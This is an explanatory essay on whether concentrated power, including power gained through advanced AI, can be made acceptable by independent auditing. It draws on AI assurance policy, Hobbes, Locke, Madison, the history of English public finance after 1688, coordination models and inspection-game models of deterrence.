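# Accepting concentrated power on condition that it is audited: when trust in oversight bodies is justified

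## What does it mean to trust power because it is audited?

Concentrated power is the ability of one group to decide matters of great consequence for others who cannot easily resist or leave. Governments and some large companies hold such power, and whoever builds the most capable AI systems may come to hold much more of it. The usual answer is oversight. State audit offices examine public accounts, inspectors visit prisons and nuclear plants, and outside accountants check the books of publicly traded companies. Many people who would otherwise object to an institution's power will tolerate it once they believe someone independent is checking what it does.

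People who trust power because it is audited believe that a group may hold great power over others if an independent overseer can find and stop abuse of that power. The group is the power holder, and an overseer is any body whose task is to check it.

The claim concerns protection against abuse, and even that requires some standard of what counts as abuse. Someone can accept the claim without thinking that the power holder will govern wisely, since a government can make honest but foolish decisions for years without giving an auditor anything to report. The claim also does not answer the democratic objection that people should have a say in decisions that bind them, because the subjects of a scrupulously audited autocrat still have no say.

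The condition has five parts:

- Independence: the power holder does not control the overseer's appointment, pay, scope, publication or dismissal.
- Access: the overseer can examine the records, systems, places and people where evidence of abuse would lie.
- Competence: the overseer can recognise abuse when the evidence is in front of it.
- Honest reporting: the overseer tells those who can act what it found, and also where it could not look.
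- Consequences: somebody then imposes a cost on the power holder or halts the activity.

An audit stops an abuse only if access, competence, honest reporting and consequences all hold, so small weaknesses in each can add up to a large one. Suppose an overseer sees the evidence of 90 percent of abuses, recognises 90 percent of the abuses it sees and reports 90 percent of those, and 90 percent of its reports lead to a halt. It then stops about 66 percent of abuses (0.9 to the fourth power). If only 10 percent of reports lead to a halt, the figure drops to about 7 percent, and even perfect inspection and reporting would raise it only to 10 percent. Independence affects all four conditions, because a power holder that controls its overseer can restrict its access, hire incompetent inspectors, edit their reports or ignore them.

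### What different overseers can see and do

No ordinary institution meets all five requirements alone. The table shows the usual pattern, though legal powers vary considerably by country.

| Overseer | What it can usually see | What it can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Records, systems and staff, at regular intervals, for comparison with a standard | Give or refuse a clean opinion; it seldom has power to punish |
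| Investigator | Evidence about one incident or suspected abuse, mostly after the event | Reconstruct what happened, name those responsible, refer the case to others |
| Regulator | Whatever the law obliges a whole industry to report, plus its own inspections | Set rules, impose fines, suspend or withdraw permission to operate |
| Court | The evidence that the parties to a case bring before it | Issue binding orders and penalties, but only once somebody brings a case |
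| Electorate | What others have made public | Remove a government at an election; it has no such hold on a company |

The people who can inspect how power is used are mostly not the people who can restrain it. An auditor may know a great deal but be able to do little more than refuse to sign off. Voters can remove a government, but they depend on others to tell them why they should. Someone who accepts power because it is audited is therefore relying both on the auditor and on its findings reaching a body that can act on them.

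All of these bodies are needed because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The shareholders of a company (the principals) hire a manager (the agent) to run it, but they cannot watch everything the manager does. If profits fall, they do not know whether the market turned or the manager spent the year on a pet project. The manager knows, but may have reason to keep quiet. Paying the manager in shares brings their interests closer, but it also gives the manager a motive to make the company look more profitable than it is. So the shareholders want an accountant to check the books.

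*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government unit, borrows the accounting profession's description of such a check. The check involves three parties: the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result. It also requires a consistently measurable subject, criteria to measure it against, sufficient evidence and a stated conclusion.

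A shareholder who doubts both the manager and the accountant can sell their shares. People who live under a government, or in an economy that depends on one company's AI, may have no such exit, and many of them never chose the power holder. They therefore have to rely more on the audit than shareholders do.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, rejected the common claim that audits exist to increase trust. She distinguished trust, which one party gives or withholds, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the party being trusted. Trust benefits those who give it only if they place it well. Otherwise it benefits swindlers such as Bernard Madoff, whom investors, many of them professionals, trusted with billions. Wrongly withholding trust also does harm, as when parents who mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella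 vaccine put their own and other people's children at risk of measles. On O'Neill's view, an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having.

Opinion polls are little help here. A 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in the UK found that 90 percent of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent trusted journalists to do so. These figures measure attitudes to types of people, and somebody who distrusts bank managers in general may have good grounds for relying on a particular one. O'Neill argued that people need to judge a particular claim or commitment by a particular person or institution, using evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Such evidence is hard to get because a fraud that everyone can detect does not work, so the untrustworthy have to hide what they are.

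In daily life people learn whom to trust by dealing with the same newsagent or neighbour many times. They cannot do that with distant institutions whose work they do not understand, so they look for indirect evidence, such as audits. According to O'Neill, audit should improve the conduct of those held to account and help outsiders decide whom to trust. A system can achieve one and fail at the other. Consent forms for medical research satisfy the rules, but few of the patients who sign them can follow them. School league tables are easy to read, but only because their compilers treat a given grade as equivalent in every subject. An overseer of concentrated power could likewise keep the power holder honest through reports that the public cannot use.

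O'Neill also pointed out that public trust had fallen during two or three decades of ever stricter accountability, and she suspected that something was wrong with this remedy. But she also argued that polls do not track trustworthiness, so lower trust ratings cannot show that conduct failed to improve. Closer scrutiny may have uncovered real wrongdoing, and she accepted that malpractice explained some of the decline. Her point about unusable evidence does not depend on this trend. The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a related worry in *The Audit Society*: political demand for accountability drove the spread of auditing into medicine, teaching and many other fields, and what people now expect of audits does not fit well with what audits can do.

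### "Justified trust" in AI policy

O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness reached British AI policy in December 2021, in the CDEI's roadmap for AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The short version cited her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and the extended version used the distinction to define justified trust as trust in a system that is trustworthy. Trust in an untrustworthy system is misplaced, while unjustified mistrust of a trustworthy one keeps people from using a good technology. Achieving justified trust requires solving an information problem (finding out whether a system deserves trust) and a communication problem (conveying the evidence at a level its users can follow).

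Trust in someone trustworthy can still be unjustified if it is right only by luck. A patient who picks a surgeon by tossing a coin may end up with a good one, but has no justification for trusting them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, rules out such cases in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* by defining justified trust as trust that is "well-founded and demonstrable". Accepting concentrated power on condition that it is audited requires this kind of trust, which rests on good evidence that the trusted body is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

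The CDEI also addressed a narrower problem than concentrated power. It wrote about AI products that a hospital or a bank might buy, and a buyer with doubts can decline the product. In the foreword to the roadmap, the minister looked forward to "the trust that will drive AI adoption". A government that hopes for adoption always has a reason to prefer more trust to less. O'Neill warned against thinking this way, although the CDEI's own formula guards against it.

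The phrase stayed in use, for example as a heading in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), but attention gradually moved from the AI systems to the people who assess them. In 2021 the CDEI had already mentioned accreditation as a way of "checking the checkers". In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's assurance market and conceded that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Certificates of competence existed, but no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issued them. Assurers also complained that clients did not give them the information they needed.

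In March 2026, Partnership on AI published *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, which argues that even rigorous evaluations fall short if nobody has confidence in the evaluators' impartiality, competence and professionalism. It proposes remedies similar to those in medicine or law: public registers, regular competence tests, peer review, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and published disciplinary decisions. It also suggests that assurers' professional bodies should be able to see client information to check their members' work. The paper is part of a series produced in collaboration with Resaro, whose announcement is titled *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*. Resaro sells AI assurance and so stands to gain from demand for it, though registers and disciplinary hearings would also apply to Resaro.

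Little of this existed by the middle of 2026. The UK government had set up a consortium, for an initial term of one year, to prepare for an AI assurance profession. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it was to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assurers need. The trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, called assurance "the infrastructure of justified trust" but acknowledged that the field had no professional body to set and uphold standards.

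Clients who choose which assurance services to buy also decide what the assurer sees. Jacob Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, reported from a Glasgow summit that same March that clients requested monitoring after a system's release less than any other service.

### Building distrust into institutions

An older approach among political theorists is to assume that checkers will fail and to design institutions accordingly. In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, the sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997) argued that democracies produce a culture of trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, limited terms, divided powers and independent courts all rest on the assumption that officials may go wrong. These safeguards let citizens take the risk of trusting. Sztompka added a second paradox, that the safeguards do most for trust when citizens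 and officials resort to them only after serious breaches.

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, carried the idea over to the people who oversee AI systems, with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, as his main example. He condensed Sztompka's list of democratic safeguards into six principles:

- Justification: institutions give reasons for the form of oversight they choose and evidence, preferably from experiments, that it works.
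- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on repeat business from one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, as on a jury, so that one corrupt member cannot settle the outcome.
- Limited competence of institutions: no overseer has authority over everything, and overseers of comparable skill check one another. ("Competence" here means legal remit.)
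- Justiciability and accountability: those whom a decision harms can complain, appeal or sue.
- Transparency: overseers publish their methods and results in a form that lay people can absorb.

Laux acknowledged that while all the principles that apply to an overseer's bad incentives should help with them, their effect on lack of skill is less certain. Rotation can even make that problem worse, because each new auditor has to learn the system. His argument concerns institutional design, mainly for public bodies, and he did not test it on working overseers. As a guide to concentrated power, it is most useful for independence and honest reporting. It is less useful for competence, which matters because an honest overseer will still miss abuse if it cannot understand what it is examining.

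Sztompka's second paradox also creates a problem for outside observers. When an overseer seldom raises the alarm, they cannot tell whether the power holder is behaving well or has captured the overseer, so that it now serves the power holder's interests.

### Judging the overseer instead of the power holder

A public that relies on an audit therefore still has to judge whether the overseer would have found and disclosed any abuse of power, instead of judging directly whether the power holder is abusing its power.

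How much a clean audit report should reassure people depends on how likely they think it is that the power holder has captured the overseer. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that the power holder is abusing its position, and that an able and honest overseer would detect abuse nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm. If that overseer reports nothing wrong, the chance of abuse falls to about 2.4 percent (0.02 divided by 0.82). Now suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that the overseer has been captured, and that a captured overseer always reports nothing wrong. The same report then lowers the chance of abuse only to about 12 percent (0.11 divided by 0.91).

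Even that is generous, because it assumes that capture is equally likely whether or not there is anything to hide. O'Neill's remark about the untrustworthy suggests that it isn't, since an abuser has a stronger motive to capture the overseer. If every abuser succeeded, a clean report would leave the estimate unchanged at 20 percent.

Judging the overseer can still be easier than judging the power holder. A person who could never assess an AI company's internal systems can find out who appoints its auditor, who pays the auditor, and who decides whether the report is published, if those arrangements are public. The overseer's job may also be narrower than the power holder's, so outsiders can compare its work with a written standard. If it has examined many institutions over the years, later events will have shown which of its clean reports were wrong. A second inspector can also repeat a sample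 of its work, although that raises the question of who checks the second inspector.

An overseer does not gain these advantages just by being called an auditor. A new overseer with a single client, a confidential standard and an unpublished report has none of them, and a single national project to build advanced AI might well have such an overseer. People asked to accept the project because it is audited would then be relying on the word of an overseer they know as little about as the project itself.

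## Can any check bind those who hold most of the power?

Suppose an honest and competent overseer reports that the power holder has committed a serious abuse. If the power holder commands the army, the courts and the treasury, it is unclear who could stop the abuse. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody could, because any limit on supreme power either fails or transfers that power to someone else.

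### Hobbes's case against limits

Hobbes published *Leviathan* (1651) after nearly a decade of civil war in England. He blamed the war on the widespread opinion that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared the power to rule. Without a common power to keep order, he argued, people live in constant danger from one another. To escape this danger, they agree with one another to obey one man or one assembly, the sovereign.

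Subjects who grant a sovereign power might want a promise in return, such as that he will govern lawfully or lose the throne. Hobbes replied in the chapter *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution* that if some subjects said he had broken the promise and others denied it, they would have no judge to settle the matter and would go back to fighting. He called promises "but words, and breath" unless force backs them, and the sovereign has the force. People who accept concentrated power on condition that someone audits it make the kind of conditional grant that Hobbes thought empty.

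Subjects could try to bind a ruler by appointing a judge over him. In the part of *Leviathan* called *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes listed the belief that the sovereign must obey the civil laws among the opinions that destroy states. He argued that whoever puts the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above him with power to punish him, "which is to make a new sovereign". The same reasoning then calls for a third sovereign to punish the second, and so on without end. Hobbes added that a ruler cannot bind himself either, because someone who can make and repeal laws can repeal any law that troubles him.

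Hobbes would have considered any auditor of a ruler useless. If the auditor can only report, the ruler can ignore it. If it can remove the ruler, it is the real ruler, and the subjects need protection from it.

Hobbes also rejected dividing power as a solution. He argued that a ruler who gives up command of the army gains nothing by keeping the courts, because he cannot enforce their judgments, and that one who gives up the power to raise money cannot pay an army. Where an assembly controls the money, one man commands the troops and several bodies make the laws, he saw three factions rather than one state. He admitted that people could imagine many evils from unlimited power, but he thought civil war was worse. He also expected a sovereign to avoid ruining his subjects, since his own strength depended on theirs.

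The power to stop someone in one matter is not the power to command in all matters, so Hobbes's endless series of sovereigns doesn't follow. A court that can strike down a king's tax cannot levy a tax of its own or declare war. Hobbes's prediction that bodies which share power will fight until one of them wins is harder to dismiss, and he had just seen it happen in the English Civil War.

### Locke and Madison reply

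John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people set up governments because without one everybody is the judge in their own case, and people judge their own cases badly. But an absolute ruler is still the judge in his own case, and Locke pointed out that "absolute monarchs are but men". His subjects have exchanged many dangerous neighbours for one dangerous ruler with an army. Locke compared accepting this to guarding against "pole-cats, or foxes" while thinking it safe "to be devoured by lions". In one respect the subjects are even worse off than before, because they have given up the right to judge and defend their own cause.

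Locke's remedy was to place lawmaking in a collective body whose members must obey the laws they make. That leaves open who judges the lawmakers. Writing about conquered peoples in the *Second Treatise*, Locke said that those with no court left to turn to may "appeal, as Jephtha did, to Heaven", meaning go to war, as that biblical commander did. Like Hobbes, Locke reached a point where no judge remains, but he concluded that subjects may sometimes try to depose their ruler, which Hobbes ruled out. Locke's argument gives people good reason to refuse an unchecked ruler, but it includes no check that works without a revolt.

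James Madison described such a check in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), which defended the proposed US Constitution. The Constitution divides power between a legislature, an executive and courts, with no body above all three. Madison argued that the officials in each department therefore need the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others. For example, a senator who loses influence whenever the president gains it has a selfish reason to resist the president. Madison summed this up as "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also insisted that the executive and the judges should not depend on the legislature for their pay, or their independence would be "merely nominal".

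If each department can obstruct the others but none can command them, Hobbes's series of ever higher judges does not begin. The drawback is deadlock, which Hobbes would have called the first stage of civil war.

Madison's pairing of means and motives also applies to auditors. An audit office may have the legal right to see every document, yet its head may risk a comfortable job and gain nothing by annoying the government. Madison's scheme weakens when officials care about something else more than their office. A legislator from the president's party, for example, may do better by covering up for the president than by defending the legislature. Madison also required that the means of defence be "commensurate to the danger of attack", so a check that could restrain a weak executive may be inadequate once the executive has grown much stronger.

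### Why anyone lent money to the English Crown

England after 1688 is the best-known historical test of whether divided power can hold a ruler to his word. Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied it through royal debt. A king who borrows money and promises to repay it in a year might not do so. His lenders therefore need a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

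A king's reputation gives him some reason to repay his debts, since defaulting makes it harder to borrow again. But a king who is losing a war may not be in power to borrow again, so he has a strong reason to take the money now. Reputation therefore restrains rulers least when they are most desperate. North and Weingast argued that lenders needed institutions that would restrain the king at those moments.

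Lenders to the early Stuart kings had no such protection. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown later cut the rate to 8 percent on its own authority and repaid nothing until 1628. By the 1630s it could not borrow from London or from abroad.

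In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost his throne, and Parliament gave it to William and Mary on new terms. The Crown could no longer raise new taxes without Parliament or dismiss judges at will. Soon afterwards Parliament also gained, for the first time, the right to audit government spending. North and Weingast connect this right with Parliament's veto over spending, because members could find out what the Crown had done with the last grant and then refuse the next one. The Crown also knew that its opponents had dethroned two kings, Charles I and James II.

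In return, Parliament agreed to give William enough tax revenue to run the government. This removed much of the Crown's motive for seizing property and allowed him to fight a major war against France. Accepting a check made the English government more powerful abroad, so a ruler may have selfish reasons to accept one.

North and Weingast's main evidence came from the loans that followed. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 percent of national output to about 40 percent. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. When a borrower wants far more money yet pays a lower rate, lenders probably see the loans as safer than before.

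Later economic historians disputed the evidence on interest rates. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that causes outside England affected them. Britain paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well, and until around 1780 it had less debt per head than Holland. In an earlier working paper, also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh reported that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of holding British government debt rose in the decades after 1688.

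These findings greatly weaken the claim that the new institutions quickly made borrowing cheap. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the institutions made large-scale borrowing possible, because the debt grew about seventeenfold in nine years, although the war with France explains why the government wanted so much. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Lenders may have had good reason to wait, because a new check has no record, and the people who rely on it cannot know how it will perform in a crisis until one happens.

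Hobbes would have asked whether the supreme power had just moved to Parliament. North and Weingast asked the same thing, since the members' motives were "no more lofty" than the king's. Part of their answer was that only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could authorise it. Independent courts protected property against both. But North and Weingast acknowledged that the designers of this arrangement had worried more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it. In the later eighteenth century the Crown's power declined, and so did the checks on Parliament. Hobbes was right about where supreme power would end up, but the balance had lasted for well over sixty years, so he was wrong that dividing that power must soon destroy the state.

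The arrangement also protected some people much better than others. Parliament represented wealth holders and used its powers to protect their wealth. Someone without property or a vote had no comparable way to make the government keep a promise.

### Two groups and one ruler

Removing a king takes many people acting together, and most would rather not go first. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as this kind of coordination problem among citizens, made harder because an abuse rarely hurts everyone equally. Weingast argues that a limit on government lasts only if officials find it in their own interest to respect it.

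Weingast's basic model has one ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can wrong either group, and he falls only if both resist. In this example, whose numbers are illustrative and not Weingast's, each group starts with 10 and the ruler takes 4 from A. A group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and A gets its 4 back.

If the theft happens once and has no later consequences, B will not help A, because B keeps 10 by doing nothing and 9 by resisting, whatever A does. A knows this and will not give up 1 on a revolt that would fail, so the ruler can rob A safely.

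Now suppose that a ruler who survives will keep abusing his power, so that each group can expect to lose another 3 later. If he falls, his successor will not abuse power. The payoffs after the theft are then as follows.

| | B resists | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A gets 9, B gets 9 (ruler falls) | A gets 2, B gets 7 (ruler stays) |
| **A does nothing** | A gets 3, B gets 6 (ruler stays) | A gets 3, B gets 7 (ruler stays) |

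This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither group can gain by changing only its own choice. If both groups resist, each gets 9 and would get less by giving up. If neither resists, A gets 3 and B gets 7, and either group would get 1 less by revolting alone. The same groups with the same interests can end up in either outcome, depending on what they expect of each other. B should resist if it thinks the chance that A will resist is greater than one in three. A should resist if it thinks the chance that B will is greater than one in seven, because A has more to gain.

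The ruler steals from A if he expects neither group to resist. If he expects both to resist, he leaves A alone and both groups keep their 10. In this good equilibrium, nobody revolts because the ruler gives them no reason to, so an outside observer could easily mistake him for a naturally decent king.

James II's reign fits the pattern. According to North and Weingast, he first deprived his Whig opponents of their political rights, and his own supporters went along. Between 1686 and 1688 he turned on those supporters, who then joined the Whigs to remove him. The settlement that followed, and the Declaration of Rights, gave people who disagreed about much else a common list of offences for which a future king would be removed in the same way.

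A list of offences helps less if people cannot tell whether the ruler has committed one. Suppose A says the ruler stole from it, while the ruler says he collected a lawful tax. B has not seen the accounts and knows that A would like a new ruler in any case. A is certain to revolt, and B must decide whether to join. If the complaint is true, B gains 2 by joining (9 instead of 7). If it is false, B helps to overthrow an honest ruler and loses, say, 4 in the resulting disorder. B should join only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the complaint is true, so it should not join if it thinks the chances are even. If an auditor whom B trusts confirms the theft and B becomes 90 percent sure, joining is worth 1.4 to B on average (0.9 times 2, minus 0.1 times 4).

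The auditor also has to publish the finding. If it sent each group a confidential letter, B would know about the theft but not whether A expected its help, and A would not know whether B had received a letter at all. After a public announcement, each group knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and knows that the other is aware of this. The announcement also gives them a moment to act. An auditor whom only A trusts cannot create this shared knowledge, because B would learn no more from its finding than it had already learned from A's complaint.

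### Why an auditor needs allies

All of this depends on the groups being strong enough to win if they act together. Suppose the ruler has an army that can defeat both of them. Joint resistance now leaves A with 2 and B with 6, each 1 less than it would get by doing nothing. Neither group will resist, even if the auditor is perfectly honest and everybody believes it. An auditor therefore adds little unless someone else has kept the power to resist.

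For example, the people who lent to James I in 1617 knew without an auditor that he had not repaid them, but they had no way to make him pay. The audit right that Parliament gained after 1688 was worth having because Parliament could also refuse the king money. North and Weingast thought the outcome might have been very different if England had had a standing army, because the Crown would have controlled it.

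Even a ruler with an army depends on other people to carry out his orders. Dragu and Polborn analysed how law can limit a government through its own administrators. If everybody knows which government actions are legitimate, and knows that everybody else knows, an official ordered to violate someone's rights can better predict what colleagues will do. This matters because a whole ministry is much harder to replace than one official who refuses alone. A credible public finding of abuse could help such officials in the same way it helps the two groups of citizens. This source of resistance shrinks as a ruler needs fewer people, which is one reason advanced AI makes the problem harder.

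A public finding also doesn't help much if the ruler has bought off the second group. If he gives B 3 of the 4 units he took from A, B gets 10 by doing nothing and 9 by resisting, so it stays out even though it knows exactly what happened. An auditor can show where the money went, which may embarrass B, but it cannot make B prefer 9 to 10. An auditor's best ally is a group that would not share in the proceeds of abuse, or that fears being the next victim more than it values its share.

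Even when nobody can currently resist, a published audit may persuade people to organise, or may preserve evidence for a court that does not yet exist. But a public that accepts concentrated power because of such an audit is relying on help that may never come. Some abuses are also more urgent to report than others. If a ruler steals from the treasury, Parliament can still refuse him money next year. If he dismisses the independent judges and takes control of the only army, nobody may be left who can act on later reports. An auditor should therefore report attacks on other people's power to resist while those people still have it, even if the attacks have not yet harmed anyone.

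### Pettit: a kind master is still a master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that applies even to a power holder who commits no abuses. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that freedom is the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he ever does. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him and lets him go where he likes, but he could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to keep him pleased. On this view, a clean audit report may show that a power holder behaved well that year, but the people under him are still dominated if he can interfere with them at will.

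The idea is much older than Pettit. Locke held that anyone who wanted absolute power over him "would use me as he pleased when he got me there". He also observed that peoples who had trusted one good man with power later found themselves under "successors of another stamp". Hobbes disagreed, because he thought of freedom as the absence of obstacles. In *Leviathan* he noted that Lucca had *Libertas* written on its turrets, but denied that its citizens were any freer from the demands of the state than the sultan's subjects in Constantinople. Pettit sides with Hobbes's contemporary James Harrington, who answered that even the sultan's greatest official kept his head only as long as his lord allowed it, while a citizen of Lucca had the protection of the law.

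Auditing a master does not end his domination of his slave. If an inspector visits the house every month and publishes what he sees, the master will probably behave better, but he still owns the slave. If he can refuse to let the inspector in, the inspections are another favour that he may withdraw. If he cannot refuse but only pays a fine for each beating, he can still beat the slave whenever he thinks it worth the money, and no later penalty helps a slave he has killed.

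The best reply for auditing draws on Pettit's own theory. He accepts that states must tax and coerce people, and he holds that a state can do so without dominating them if they control how it uses its power, partly by contesting its decisions before independent bodies. A strong neighbour could knock me down, but he does not dominate me if the police and the courts will reliably deal with him. Likewise, a power holder can no longer interfere at will if it cannot act without the auditor finding out and a legislature or court will then stop it. An audit that is part of such a system therefore removes some domination.

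Other philosophers doubt that domination matters apart from the likelihood of interference. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that people are unfree to the extent that others will probably interfere with them. On this view, an audit that made abuse very unlikely would secure most of the freedom worth wanting, even if abuse remained possible. Pettit replies that a slave who makes a beating unlikely by flattering his master is still not free, so it matters why abuse is unlikely. By this standard, an audit is a better safeguard than flattery, provided that the power holder cannot cancel it.

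Hobbes's problem recurs here in another form, because any coalition strong enough to bring down the power holder is also strong enough to mistreat people outside the coalition. In 2017, the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that this difficulty makes freedom as Pettit defines it impossible. Pettit's defenders can reply that a power does not dominate people who control it as equals. But an auditor and a few powerful allies do not give everyone an equal share of control. If only the legislature can order an investigation, someone the power holder has wronged depends on the legislators' goodwill. That person is in a stronger position if anyone affected can demand an investigation and a court must act on the result.

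## How much inspection does it take to deter abuse?

A power holder may abuse its position even when a court or legislature is strong enough to punish it, because it expects not to be caught. A simple calculation gives the amount of inspection needed to deter abuse.

Suppose an abuse is worth G to the power holder if it goes unpunished. If punishment follows, the power holder loses the gain and also pays a cost F, such as a fine, a prison term or the loss of office. If the chance of punishment is p, the abuse brings in (1 − p)G − pF on average. A power holder that cares only about this average has no reason to go ahead if the result is zero or less, which is the case when

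p ≥ G / (G + F).

Abuse is punished only if the overseer inspects the case and finds the abuse, and a sanction follows. So p, the probability of punishment, is the inspection rate multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds the abuse and the chance that a finding leads to a sanction.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the probability that an abuse is punished, p, must reach 0.2. If inspections detect half of the abuses in the cases they cover, and half of those detections lead to a sanction, only a quarter of inspected abuses are punished. The overseer must then inspect 80 percent of cases. If detection and sanction each succeeded 80 percent of the time, inspecting about 31 percent would be enough.

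| Gain (G) | Penalty (F) | Chance of punishment needed | Inspection rate needed if detection and sanction each succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 100 | 40 | 0.71 | No rate is enough |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.96 | No rate is enough |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.25 | 100% |

When the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is still 40, p must exceed 0.96. Even if the overseer inspected everything, p would reach only 0.25 at these rates of detection and sanction, so the penalty would have to be three times the gain. Such a penalty may not exist, because nobody can lose more than they have. A ruler who expects to lose power next month has little left for a court to take, like the king in North and Weingast's account who is losing a war and has no reason to protect his credit.

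The required chance of punishment also depends on whether the punishment takes back the gain. If a company pays a fine but keeps the market it won by breaking the rules, p must be at least G/F. For a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, that raises the required chance from 0.20 to 0.25. For a gain of 1,000 and the same penalty, even certain punishment would not deter the company.

### Deterring an abuse and interrupting it

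The calculation holds only if the penalty can still be imposed after the abuse succeeds, and some abuses prevent that. A president who illegally takes control of the courts and the army will not stand trial for it if the plan works, because the people who would have tried him now take his orders. An overseer that can only report afterwards adds nothing to p in this case, however large the legal penalty is.

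When a power holder who completes an abuse would escape the penalty, only the prospect of interruption can deter them. Interrupting an abuse means stopping it after it has begun but before it is complete. The condition for deterrence is the same as before, except that p is now the chance that somebody stops the abuse in time.

That chance can be much lower than the chance of eventual discovery. Suppose an overseer makes one inspection a year, on a random day, and a seizure of power takes six months to prepare. The inspection has a 50 percent chance of falling in that period. If the authorities need two months to act on a finding, the inspection must fall in the first four months, and the chance of that is a third. If detection and intervention each succeed half the time, the overseer stops about 8 percent of attempts. The same yearly inspection would lead to punishment for 25 percent of ordinary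 thefts, assuming the records survive until the inspector arrives.

### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce abuse

If inspection is expensive, a government might prefer to raise the penalty and inspect less. Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime supports the idea that heavier penalties reduce crime. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis objected that this reasoning treats the police like the weather. Going out without an umbrella doesn't make rain more likely, but the police do respond to how many people are speeding. Tsebelis called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

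Some illustrative numbers make his argument easier to follow. A power holder who commits an abuse gains 10 if the overseer doesn't inspect and loses 40 if it does, because inspection always leads to punishment. The overseer loses 1 when it inspects and 10 when it misses an abuse, perhaps through a later scandal.

| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Power holder abuses** | Power holder −40, overseer −1 | Power holder +10, overseer −10 |
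| **Power holder complies** | Power holder 0, overseer −1 | Power holder 0, overseer 0 |

If the overseer always inspects, the power holder complies. But then the inspections are a waste of money, so the overseer stops, the power holder starts to abuse its power, and the overseer resumes inspecting. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side acts at random with probabilities that give the other no reason to change. The overseer inspects 20 percent of the time, which makes abuse and compliance equally attractive to the power holder. The power holder abuses its power 10 percent of the time, so the overseer's average loss from skipping an inspection is 1 (10 percent of 10), the same as the cost of inspecting.

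If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the overseer needs to inspect only 10 percent of the time, half as often as before, to keep the power holder indifferent. The rate of abuse stays at 10 percent because it depends on the overseer's costs, which have not changed. Tsebelis proved this result for any payoffs with the same ordering. He also proved that rewarding good behaviour, like punishing bad behaviour more heavily, reduces enforcement and leaves the rate of violations unchanged.

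In this model, the way to reduce abuse is to change the overseer's incentives. Abuse would fall to 5 percent if an inspection lowered the overseer's payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, or if a missed abuse lowered it by 20 instead of 10. Madison's demand that officials have "personal motives" to resist one another follows the same logic.

The result depends on an overseer that adjusts its effort to the rate of abuse. Tsebelis accepted that a heavier penalty would reduce violations in the short run, until the police noticed and relaxed. An overseer may take years to notice, since the abuses it misses are hard to count. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco thought the game should be a repeated one, and Peter Ordeshook objected to leaving out everyone except the police and the public. Their criticisms are reasons to doubt that abuse would remain at exactly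 the same level, but they do not justify assuming that inspectors will keep working equally hard once heavier penalties seem to have solved the problem.

### Committing to inspect

An overseer can escape the mixed equilibrium by announcing an inspection strategy and committing to it before the power holder responds. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. In the example, if the overseer commits to inspecting slightly more than 20 percent of the time, the power holder has no reason to abuse its power. The overseer's average cost falls from 1 to about 0.2, and abuse falls from 10 percent to zero. A heavier penalty now helps too. With a penalty of 90, inspecting slightly more than 10 percent of the time is enough to keep abuse at zero.

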